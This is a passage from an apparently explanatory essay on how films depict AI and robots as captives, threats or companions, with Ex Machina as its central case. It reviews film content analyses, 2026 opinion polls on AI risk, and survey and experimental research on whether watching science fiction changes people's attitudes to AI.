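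Two experts then scored each machine on nine features, including friendliness, consciousness, language, learning, connection to networks and human shape. The scale had five levels from 0 to 1. An animal-shaped machine, for example, got 0.25 for human shape. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.86.

The computational part had two steps. Principal component analysis looks for a few combined scales that preserve as much as possible of the variation in many separate scores. The researchers named the first two scales "intelligence" and "humanity", the second meaning familiarity with human society. Cluster analysis then grouped machines with similar scores, and the researchers cut the resulting tree into four types:

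| Type | Number | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Humanlike body, conscious, fluent | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | Conscious, usually a vehicle or tool that works with people | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked, versatile, less tied to a body | Skynet in *The Terminator* |
| Machine | 18 | Inflexible, little language or consciousness | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

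The two scales capture only 43% of the variation, so the types are a convenient way to divide the machines rather than natural kinds. The human type had the highest average friendliness, 0.84, although the differences in friendliness between the types were not statistically significant. A humanlike body was therefore not a sign of menace in this sample. Any type could cause trouble. Machine-type systems do damage because they are too rigid, and buddies such as HAL can go out of control when their orders conflict.

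The human type's share also seems to fall over time. It accounts for seven of the 12 machines from 1912 to 1945, 32 of 74 from 1946 to 1995, and seven of 29 after that. Infrastructure is the largest type in the last period, with 11. Writers may have moved from robots to networks as computers spread, and the absence of any infrastructure-type machine before 1970 supports this. The rule favouring originals would also produce a decline, because a humanlike robot from 2010 that resembled one from 1950 was less likely to be selected, however many readers it had.

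In workshops that concentrated on the English-speaking West, the Royal Society found that portrayals of AI tend to make machines humanoid and exaggerate their masculine or feminine features. The Terminator, for example, is a hugely muscular man, and Ava is a conventionally beautiful woman. The report's exceptions are mostly books, such as Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds govern a society without needing humanlike bodies.

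Portrayals of robots and AI may vary by country as well as by medium. The Royal Society's report announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat, and noted that Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools. Saffari and colleagues consider their neglect of Japanese animation a serious gap. Their count covers Western popular cinema, and audiences elsewhere may have grown up with different portrayals.

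### Threat, liberation and love

Classifying plots makes films look more hostile than classifying robots does. Hammele, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, sorted 71 feature films from 1970 to 2020 by their central story. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, gives the totals, which add up to 70:

- In 29 films, an AI threatens people. It endangers society as a whole in 15 of them and individuals in 14.
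- In 21, an AI gets free of people who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it. The AI resembles an adult in 11 and a child or teenager in ten.
- In 20, the story is about a relationship with an AI, most often a romance.

The AI is evil in the threat films, good in the liberation films, and harder to judge in the relationship films. Threat is the most common plot, but it does not account for most of the films, and only about a fifth of the films put all of society in danger. Not all of those are takeover stories, because an AI can endanger a society without wanting to rule it.

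Hammele counted only Western films in which an AI acts in a recognisable near future on Earth. This excludes *Star Wars*, whose helpful droids are in the Iranian sample. In The Conversation (2024), Murphy described another study, which covered more than 50 films about human-level AI. Murphy found that fear of AI changed little while its setting moved from the cold war to the space race, video games and the internet. Films of recent decades question that fear more and have more likeable machines, such as the rubbish-collecting robot in *WALL-E*. Murphy and Hammele both chose films in which the AI is central to the story, and a central character is more likely to cause trouble than a robot in the background. This probably explains much of the apparent disagreement with the loyalty count.

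*Ex Machina* falls between two of Hammele's groups. Ava's captivity and planned erasure closely match the liberation plot, but she is also cunning and manipulative, like the machines that were replacing physically powerful ones in the threat films of the 2010s. Hammele found that films increasingly mixed the three plots from 2010 onwards, and Ava's ambiguous escape fits that trend.

The Royal Society says that popular portrayals of AI tend towards two extremes, exaggerated optimism and melodramatic pessimism. The optimistic extreme includes an end to disease, ageing and work. In the pessimistic one, machines make people obsolete, enslave them or destroy them. This judgment comes from workshops, and it fits films about the fate of humanity better than it fits the 20 relationship films, where the worst outcome may be heartbreak.

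### The hope behind the escape

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works, both fictional and nonfictional, and arranged what they found in four pairs:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
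| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its makers |

In each pair, the hope turns into the fear when people lose control. A machine that does all the work, for example, becomes threatening once people no longer decide what it does. The Royal Society's list of extreme hopes and fears follows the same pairs and cites the same two researchers, so it isn't independent support for the pairs.

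A takeover story such as *The Terminator* fits the last pair. The military builds Skynet to gain power over its enemies, and Skynet attacks everyone. In escape stories, the captives are usually workers or companions, such as the replicants in *Blade Runner* and Kyoko in *Ex Machina*, whom people make in the hope of ease or gratification. The fears paired with those hopes are redundancy and loneliness, but escape stories show an uprising instead.

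Dihal gives a reason for this in a lecture. An intelligent machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes, and these would also give it enough autonomy to refuse. A companion that understands its owner well enough to be good company may also realise that it wants to leave. An escape story therefore needs no evil programmer or faulty circuit, because the qualities the owner wanted also give the machine a will of its own.

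However, all eight entries in the scheme are human hopes and fears. It leaves out the captive robot's wish for freedom, which an audience may share for most of a film. Hammele's liberation category covers that wish. An analysis that classified *Ex Machina* only as an "uprising" film would not explain why some viewers wanted Ava to get out.

### Is Ex Machina typical?

A comparison with six other well-known works shows where Garland's film follows convention. Because those works were chosen deliberately, the comparison cannot show how common each pattern is.

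| Work | Who is captive | Who is sympathetic | What harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Nobody; Skynet runs military defences | The humans it hunts | Nuclear war and an attempt to exterminate the survivors |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | Sonny, a robot facing destruction | Sonny and the detective who comes to trust him | A central computer uses other robots to seize a city |
| *Her* (2013) | Nobody by force, but Samantha is a product with an owner | Samantha and her owner, Theodore | Heartbreak |
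| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava, Kyoko and earlier robots | Ava or Caleb, depending on the viewer | One man dies and another is left locked in |
| *Westworld* (series, 2016–2022) | Androids in a theme park | The androids, at least at first | A massacre; later, control over most of humanity |
| *Companion* (2025) | Iris, whose boyfriend controls her through an app | Iris | Several killings, starting with one he engineered |
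| *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) | M3GAN, whom her maker first puts in a harmless toy body | M3GAN, the villain of the previous film | A military android kills people and threatens far more |

All of these films except *The Terminator* invite some sympathy for the machine, and in that film's 1991 sequel a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy. A fan of these films could easily have spent more time hoping a robot would go free than fearing that it would.

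*I, Robot* and *M3GAN 2.0* each have one sympathetic machine and one villainous one. Sonny is a decent captive, while VIKI, the computer that controls the other robots, is a tyrant. M3GAN helps people fight AMELIA, the military android. This contrast lets viewers enjoy a robot's escape or return while still fearing AI in general. *Ex Machina* gives both roles to Ava, a prisoner who has good reason to kill her jailer but also abandons the man who helped her, leaving him to die.

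*Companion* is closest to *Ex Machina* in plot. Iris believes that she is human and that Josh loves her, but he owns her and has altered her settings so that she will kill for his benefit. She gets hold of the controls, eventually kills him and drives away. The film makes her much easier to forgive than Ava, because the first man she kills is attacking her and Josh has betrayed her from the start. Caleb's fate remains more unusual than the captivity, seduction or murder in *Ex Machina*.

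The harm also varies widely. *Westworld* begins as an escape story and becomes a takeover story, with one of its androids ruling most of humanity by the fourth season. *Ex Machina* ends at a city intersection, soon after its robot escapes. *Her* has no violence, but a report from SWPS University in Poland groups it with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as a story of machines dominating people, emotionally in *Her* and socially in the other two. "Dominating" seems the wrong word for Samantha, the AI in *Her*, because when she outgrows her user Theodore and leaves, he loses any control over her but can still run his own life.

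The first *M3GAN* (2022) is about a killer doll, but it also raises a quieter worry about parenting. KinoCheck's *AI Out Of Control*, a short guide on a film trailer site, describes the film as a criticism of parents who hand responsibility to technology too casually. M3GAN's maker builds the doll partly so that she won't have to look after her orphaned niece. The story therefore begins with a passive loss of control, as an adult gives up a job she ought to be doing.

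Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* (2026), about Sam Altman and the rise of OpenAI, has little in common with the robot jailbreak. *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) describes a scheming Altman and a chilling warning about AI, with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever as its moral centre. Amazon MGM shelved the $40 million film before the distributor Neon took it up, and ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) gives its release month as December. *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future* (Zacharek, 2026) finds it despairing but exhilarating. A film can evidently express dread of AI through the people who build it, which is also how Garland wanted audiences to take *Ex Machina*.

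The other film, *Klara and the Sun*, keeps the humanlike robot but adapts a story without a revolt. Flickering Myth's *Movie Review* (2026) lists Taika Waititi as director and Jenna Ortega first in the cast. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel, a family buys Klara as a companion for a sick girl. Klara remains devoted to the girl and ends up in a scrapyard, where she sorts through her memories without resentment.

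### Why drama favours a body, a face and a conflict

An actor can show a machine's feelings without any explanation. The Royal Society notes that viewers easily identify with the robots in *Westworld* because they are watching human actors express human emotions. A data centre has no face or body to show fear when someone is about to switch it off. The AIs in *Her* and *2001* also lack bodies, but actors provide their voices. Saffari and colleagues concluded that science fiction films treat speech as a necessity for AI because it provides a personality as well as a means of communication.

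A humanlike body also helps the plot because it lets a robot hide among people, and the discovery that a character is an android is a popular twist. But robots that look almost human can make audiences uncomfortable, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Designers often add a sign that the character is artificial, such as the bright green eyes of the robots in the series *Humans*. Ava's transparent torso also shows that she is artificial, and the audience has already seen it by the time she covers it with skin.

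Conflict is even harder to avoid. A story in which nothing goes wrong is dull, so even a writer who believes AI will be wonderful needs something to go wrong. The machine doesn't have to be the villain, as the liberation films show, but one character has to want something that another refuses to give. A story about a locked-up robot provides this conflict with one room and a small cast.

Financial incentives then encourage studios to repeat themselves. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski, who complained that studios approve films based on past films because "Originality cannot be economically modelled". *The Terminator* (1984) had five sequels by 2019. The Royal Society adds that copying past films can also speed up change, because one unconventional success gives studios a new model to follow.

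These pressures make it risky to infer what film-makers believe from the number of dangerous machines on screen. A murder mystery doesn't show how common its writer thinks murder is. Garland described himself as being on the machine's side, but he still made a thriller with two stabbings.

### What a count leaves out

All of these studies analyzed the stories themselves, and none surveyed audiences. Saffari and colleagues predict from the fluent robots in their sample that the public has come to expect fully humanlike interaction, but they say this needs to be tested with questionnaires. Osawa and colleagues also caution that their analysis shows correlations rather than causes.

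Most counts also give each film or robot the same weight, so a loyal robot in a little-known Spanish drama counts as much as the Terminator, which far more people have seen. Viewers also may not remember scenes in proportion to their screen time. Someone may watch Ava suffer for an hour and a half and remember mainly the stabbing. Hammele argues that AI in films almost always stands for something else, but a scholar may be right about what it stands for even if most of the audience sees only a robot.

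The counts show that "watching science fiction" is a poor description of what someone has absorbed. If cultivation is at work, the Iranian team's figures for servants suggest that regular viewers should come to expect loyalty. Hammele's figures for plots suggest that they should most expect danger and, almost as much, a good machine trying to escape bad people. A survey that records only how many such films people watch cannot separate these influences, which could cancel each other out.

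## Surveys: do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

Survey results are mixed. A 2015 American survey found that people with more exposure to science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI. Another, from 2020, found no overall link between watching science fiction and supporting or opposing AI. In some studies of attitudes to robots, people who had seen more robots on screen were less anxious about them. All of these studies predate a sharp rise in worry about AI, so they may not explain how people feel now.

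### How worried people are in 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in 2026 about whether AI might act against people or wipe them out. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, a scenario close to the plot of a robot film. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered threats to human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) described a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC about what the government should prioritise. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported the results of a Politico poll about the chance that AI could destroy humanity.

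Three polls from earlier in the year used milder or stricter questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll on whether extinction is likely. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) compared concern with excitement. The polling company YouGov (2026) let people choose words to describe their feelings.

| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
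|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Whether the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control | About 80% say it should |
| Politico, from Landymore | Over 2,000 US adults, September | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds say at least "moderate"; 17% are "almost certain" |
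| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |
| The Argument, from Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% say it is |
| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, 31 March–2 April | Words that describe feelings about advances in AI | 54% cautious, 47% concerned, 23% scared |

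The results differ so much partly because people can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred may still be very concerned, because the outcome is so bad. Voters in Jain's survey had to say whether extinction was likely, and far fewer agreed. Even those who did rarely treated it as urgent. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of the two most important issues.

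The AP-NORC question measures what people want the government to do, and people may want it to keep AI under control without expecting AI to escape human control. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) call the risk of AI evading human control "once the stuff of science fiction". But a truck driver they interviewed in Minnesota was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

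Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. About half (52%) chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, which is the danger Ava represents in *Ex Machina*.

In the July survey reported in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. This question is closer to the android theme, but respondents may have been thinking of chatbots or faked videos rather than androids.

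None of these questions mentions films, so the answers cannot show where the worry came from, but changes over time offer some clues. Pew found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. YouGov (2023) also found that the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points that year, after six years of tracking. ChatGPT had just become famous, and senior figures in the field had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Robot films had been around for decades, so they cannot explain the timing by themselves, but they could still have influenced how people interpreted ChatGPT and the warnings.

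Worry about extinction has fallen as well as risen. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When the company asked 1,110 people in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, 36% were. The figure was 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. That fits poorly with the theory that people fear AI because they know it only from films, although people don't always judge their own knowledge well.

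Since then, liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups have had access to the same *Terminator* films, so the films could explain the split only if liberals had begun to watch more of them or take them more seriously. Politics and news seem likelier causes.

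### What comes to mind first

People may picture a film robot when they hear "AI" even if the film didn't frighten them. To test this, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 US adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Two coders sorted the answers into categories, which could overlap.

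Robots were by far the most common answer, mentioned by 554 people (29%). Another 245 mentioned computers. Only 203 named a science fiction portrayal. Of those, 35 named the Terminator or Skynet, 15 named *I, Robot* and ten named HAL or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Ex Machina* was not among the five most common titles. More people mentioned Amazon's voice assistant Alexa (45) than the Terminator or Skynet.

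A further 260 people described AI as dangerous or out of control, which the researchers call the "Pandora's box" frame. Of these, 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world, 39 mentioned surveillance and 38 mentioned lost jobs. So fewer than 3% of the whole sample thought first of the outcome shown in takeover films.

The robot answers are consistent with the idea that people get their picture of AI from fiction, but they don't prove it, because someone who typed "robots" might have been thinking of Ava, a factory arm or a robot vacuum.

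Fear and fiction also seldom appeared in the same answer, with only 1% of people both describing AI as a Pandora's box and naming a science fiction portrayal. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, people who named a portrayal supported AI about as much as everyone else, whereas those who described a Pandora's box supported it less. But many answers were only a word or two long, so a person who typed "Terminator" may have meant that AI will kill us all or may have been naming a famous robot. Researchers who interviewed people in Budapest could ask them what they meant.

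British answers were similar. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 (25%) mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. Some people expressed anxiety unprompted, and 36 wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

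The same survey tested the eight hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about intelligent machines. For "uprising", people read that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. About 44% had heard this idea in the media or in conversation, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely to come true. The wording is milder than the plots of the films, since a computer can become more powerful than people without rebelling against them.

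In one comparison, a little-known fear about AI worried as many people as a well-known one, which counts against the idea that hearing frightening stories is what makes people afraid. Over half of people (55%) had heard that AI might replace the need for humans, and 51% were concerned about it. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company to each other's, but 51% were concerned about that too. Cave and colleagues admit that the wording of these two items overlapped, which may have made the answers more similar. Even so, many people evidently found the second idea worrying the first time they read it.

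In *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Through Entertainment Media* (2022), Karim Nader and colleagues used focus groups and an online survey in the United States to study whether people believe what they see on screen. Most respondents thought AI could replace human jobs, and few thought it could feel emotion. Those who considered screen portrayals realistic were more likely to see AI as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a tool for surveillance.

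This finding fits *Her* and *The Terminator* well. It also suggests that what people believe about a film may matter more than how many films they have seen. But the influence could run the other way, because someone who already expects a robot apocalypse has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

### Whether heavier viewers are more afraid

The main evidence linking exposure to science fiction with fear of robots and AI comes from a representative survey of 1,541 American adults in 2015. *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, 2017) measured fear by combining several questions, including how afraid people were of robots that make their own decisions and of robots that replace workers. About a quarter of people had a heightened level of fear, and people with more exposure to science fiction tended to be more afraid.

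People who feared other things, such as unemployment, also tended to fear robots and AI. Some people may be more fearful in general, and a taste for frightening films could be part of the same temperament. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether the viewing or the fear came first. A high score could also come largely from worry about jobs, which has little to do with fear of a robot escaping.

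In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked people how often they watched science fiction shows and films, with four answers ranging from nearly every day to less than a few times a month. They also asked whether people favoured developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. They averaged these three answers on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose AI) to 4 (strongly support it). About six months later, they interviewed 1,205 of the same people again.

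Among people who started with the same level of support in March, the amount they watched did not predict how their support had changed by the autumn. Nor did it predict their level of support in March.

The estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect over those months in 2020, though science fiction could still have been turning viewers against AI slowly. Each step up the viewing scale was associated with 0.02 points more support in the second interview, with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the lightest and heaviest viewers runs from about 0.12 points less support to 0.24 points more.

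But the researchers found that the relationship between viewing and support depended on two other habits: following technology news and talking about technology with family, friends or colleagues. Statisticians call this an interaction. The table gives the support their model predicted for the second interview.

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
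| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Among people who rarely followed technology news, watching science fiction made almost no difference to support for AI. Among those who followed it closely, support was more than half a point higher for fans than for non-viewers. Brewer and colleagues think the news may have helped fans interpret the films. In a sample of 114 American news stories from the period, 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. A fan who read such stories might have concluded that a helpful machine like Data in *Star Trek* was plausible and that Skynet was exaggerated.

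Talking about technology was associated with the opposite result, lower support. Among non-viewers, people who often talked about it were only slightly less supportive than those who rarely did, but among fans the gap was nearly a full point. Fans who often talked about technology were the only group in the table to fall below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers suggest that frightening machines make better conversation than friendly ones. That sounds right, but they didn't record what anyone talked about.

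The table treats the two habits separately, although many people have both. When the published coefficients are added up, including one for the combination of news and conversation, the effects almost cancel out. Someone who does all three things nearly every day is predicted to be only about a tenth of a point more supportive than an otherwise similar person who rarely does any of them. Adding the interactions to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

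If the researchers are right about the news, the first interaction may since have reversed, though someone would have to repeat the survey to find out. In 2020 the news mostly reassured science fiction fans. In September 2026 they could read about rogue AI agents and hear company leaders calling for a slowdown, which might make the menacing films look more realistic than the friendly ones.

Studies of robots, as opposed to AI in general, tend to find less negative attitudes among viewers. Laurel Riek and colleagues (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, compared the number of robot films people had seen with their scores on the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, a standard questionnaire. People who had seen more of the films tended to have less negative attitudes. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2016), in *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, surveyed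 379 older adults with an average age of 66. Those who could recall more robots from the media were less anxious about them. People who recalled humanlike robots, or ones that aroused sympathy, also tended to have more positive attitudes.

The sympathy result is relevant to escape stories, which often put the audience on the robot's side. It suggests that viewers who pitied Ava might have come away less wary of robots, as Garland would have wanted. But people who already like robots may find them easier to pity and remember.

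In an online survey, Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer (*Great Expectations?*, 2019) found that people who knew more fictional robots they saw as negative were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat to humans. People who were more familiar with robots in the media also had higher expectations of what robots can do. Both findings fit the idea that people get their expectations of robots from fiction. They also help explain why counting the films people have seen might show no link with fear, since someone who has seen ten lovable robots would get the same score as someone who has seen ten murderous ones.

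### Why the studies disagree

The studies did not all measure fear. Liang and Lee did, but Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI, which can coexist with fear. Someone terrified of a badly designed AI might want the government to pay for more research. The robot questionnaire that Riek and colleagues used includes items about feeling nervous around robots in everyday situations. A fan of robot films could easily get over that nervousness and still believe that a superintelligent machine would be impossible to control. Young and Carpenter found a link between viewing and opinion when people had just been thinking about science fiction, but they asked about autonomous weapons, so killer robots were the subject of the question rather than a distant possibility.

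The measures of viewing are just as varied. The category "science fiction shows and movies" covers *Ex Machina*, *WALL-E*, and space adventures in which AI hardly matters. Brewer and colleagues suspect that they found no overall link because the genre mixes menacing and friendly machines.

People also choose what they watch, so the result may depend on whether robot films attract people who are already enthusiastic about AI or already worried about it. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for several traits that might influence both viewing and opinion, including how much people relied on technology and how far they deferred to scientists. In the first interview, deference to scientific authority was one of the strongest predictors of support for AI, while viewing was not a significant predictor. It would be useful to know whether the link that Liang and Lee found would remain after the same adjustments.

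The studies also date from different years. Riek and colleagues published their results when few people had experience of anything they would have called AI. Liang and Lee conducted their survey in the year *Ex Machina* opened in American cinemas, after months of publicity for warnings from Stephen Hawking and others. Brewer and colleagues interviewed people in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when CBS News was describing doctors using AI to fight the virus. Science fiction could have affected viewers differently in each of these years, because they were comparing it with different experiences and news of real AI.

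Finally, six months is a short time to look for cultivation, which should build up over years of viewing. A person who decided that machines were dangerous after watching *The Terminator* in 1984 would have held that opinion in both of Brewer and colleagues' interviews and added nothing to the measured change. The March interview allows a fairer test because heavier and lighter viewers can be compared on the attitudes they had already formed. Heavier viewers were, if anything, slightly more supportive of AI in that interview, but the difference was not statistically significant.

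Brewer and colleagues cite earlier American research that connected science fiction viewing with attitudes to several other new technologies. Some later American surveys have linked viewing with support for those technologies. That link is easier to explain if people who like imagining new technology also like the real thing than if the genre mainly teaches people to fear inventions.

### Japan and other countries

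Comparing countries might avoid the problem of self-selection, because nobody chooses the stories they grow up with. Japan is the usual test case. The Royal Society contrasted the friendly robots of Japanese fiction with the Terminator. If stories determine attitudes, Japanese people should be unusually relaxed about robots.

For *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale to 467 people from seven countries. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans, whose film industry had produced the Terminator, were the most positive, and the Mexicans were the most negative. But about half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the rest came from universities,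 so they were not typical of their countries.

*Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (MacDorman et al., 2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans on tests of automatic associations, which measure how quickly people pair ideas. Growing up with friendly robot cartoons had apparently not removed that association among the Japanese staff, though Japanese audiences have also seen many armed robots, including in their own animation.

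*Cross-cultural Narratives of Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, by Ingvild Bode and colleagues (2024), extended the comparison to France, India, Japan and the United States. Such work is valuable because most research on AI stories has focused on those told in English. But it can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the four countries differ in military history, economies and trust in government as well as in their films.

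Britain and the United States differ less, and their levels of worry look similar. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Nine months later, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival. The two countries share most of their robot films, but they also share much of their news about AI and use many of the same chatbots.

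## Experiments: what changes after people see a fictional robot

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether a film changes attitudes, because researchers choose at random who watches it. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what they saw. Few such experiments have used fictional robots, and most of those showed people only a picture, a label or a few minutes of video. One team did show a whole film, but it was about a gentle robot.

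### A gentle film about a robot

*Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his humanoid service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which three journalists set out to interview the inventor of a time machine. Both 2012 films ran just under an hour and a half and had the same IMDb rating. None of the students had seen or heard of either film, and the two groups found their films equally absorbing.

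The students answered three sets of questions on five-point scales right after the film and again about 16 days later. The sets measured how clear an idea they had of humanoid robots that help elderly people, how well such robots fitted their principles and their view of themselves, and whether they would use one for themselves or for a relative.

Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored a point higher on clarity, and the gap was still 0.97 points two weeks later. Their willingness to use a robot was 0.16 points higher immediately afterward and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, but neither difference was statistically significant.

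The result for clarity supports the claim that people get their picture of a technology from stories. It is also easy to explain, because one question was whether students could name several chores a robot could do for an elderly person, and half of them had just watched a robot look after one.

The researchers also report that the film had an indirect effect on willingness, which they calculate in three steps:

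1. Watching the robot film raised clarity by 1.00 point.
2. Students who scored one point higher on clarity scored 0.38 points higher on how well robots fitted their view of themselves.
3. Students who scored one point higher on that fit scored 0.79 points higher on willingness.

Multiplying the three gives 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.70. On this account, the film made robots easier to imagine, so they felt more relevant to the student's own life, which made the student more willing to use one.

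The film raised willingness by 0.30 points along one path but by only 0.16 points overall, because the overall figure is the sum of every path, including negative ones. Subtracting the 0.30 and a direct effect of 0.03 from the overall figure leaves about −0.17 for the remaining paths. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology can also put people off it. For example, someone who understands what a care robot does may realise that they would hate to depend on one.

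The evidence for the indirect path is weaker than it looks, because random assignment supports a causal conclusion only for the first step. In the other two steps, the researchers compared students who differed for unknown reasons, and a student who simply likes robots would score high on both fit and willingness. The questions also overlap, since one set measures whether students are reluctant to imagine robots supporting elderly people, and another measures whether they could imagine using such a robot in old age.

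The total effect is more useful than the indirect effect for judging what a film does to public opinion, because a person's final attitude combines all the influences on it. In this experiment, the film didn't detectably change how willing students were to have a robot, even though it greatly changed how well they could picture one. Someone who read only about the indirect effect might conclude that robot films make people more willing to have a robot, which wasn't shown.

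The trial did not rule out an effect either. The 95% interval for the immediate total effect runs from about a third of a point less willingness to two-thirds of a point more. A trial with 56 people can reliably detect only differences of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary, which would be a very large effect for a single film. Students who were more absorbed in the film did not respond to it differently from the others, but the trial was too small for this to be strong evidence about narrative transportation.

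In an earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015), which Appel and colleagues summarise, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did, apparently because it seemed more human. Fiction therefore doesn't always make robots more frightening. But eeriness is a reaction to how a robot seems, and a person could find a robot charming and still believe it would be dangerous if it got loose.

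### Menacing pictures and frightening labels

Many people see the Terminator in newspaper illustrations rather than in a cinema. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how such pictures affect support for AI. The experiment was part of Brewer and colleagues' March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans. All participants read a short definition of AI. The researchers varied the accompanying text and picture, then asked everyone the same three questions about their support for AI.

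The text and the picture each had four versions. One text added that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, another added that it brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", a third included both statements, and the last added neither. Some people saw Amazon's Echo Dot and Apple's Siri logo, some saw two real personal robots, and some saw no picture. The rest saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film.

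The text made a small difference to average support, again on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Added text | Average support |
|---|---|
| Benefits only | 2.59 |
| Benefits and dangers | 2.55 |
| Nothing | 2.50 |
| Dangers only | 2.41 |

The only reliable difference was between people who read about benefits alone and people who read about dangers alone. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra text.

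By themselves, pictures of Skynet and Ultron did not make people detectably more opposed to AI than pictures of a smart speaker did. Differences as large as those observed would occur by chance about one time in four.

However, the effect of a picture depended on the text beside it. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read about dangers and saw the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who read about benefits and saw the Echo Dot and Siri. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from a picture alone, and that a matching sentence helped them interpret it.

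The 0.48-point gap between those two groups overstates the pictures' effect, because the text differed too. Those groups were also the highest and lowest of 16. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest. The interaction was statistically significant but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support.

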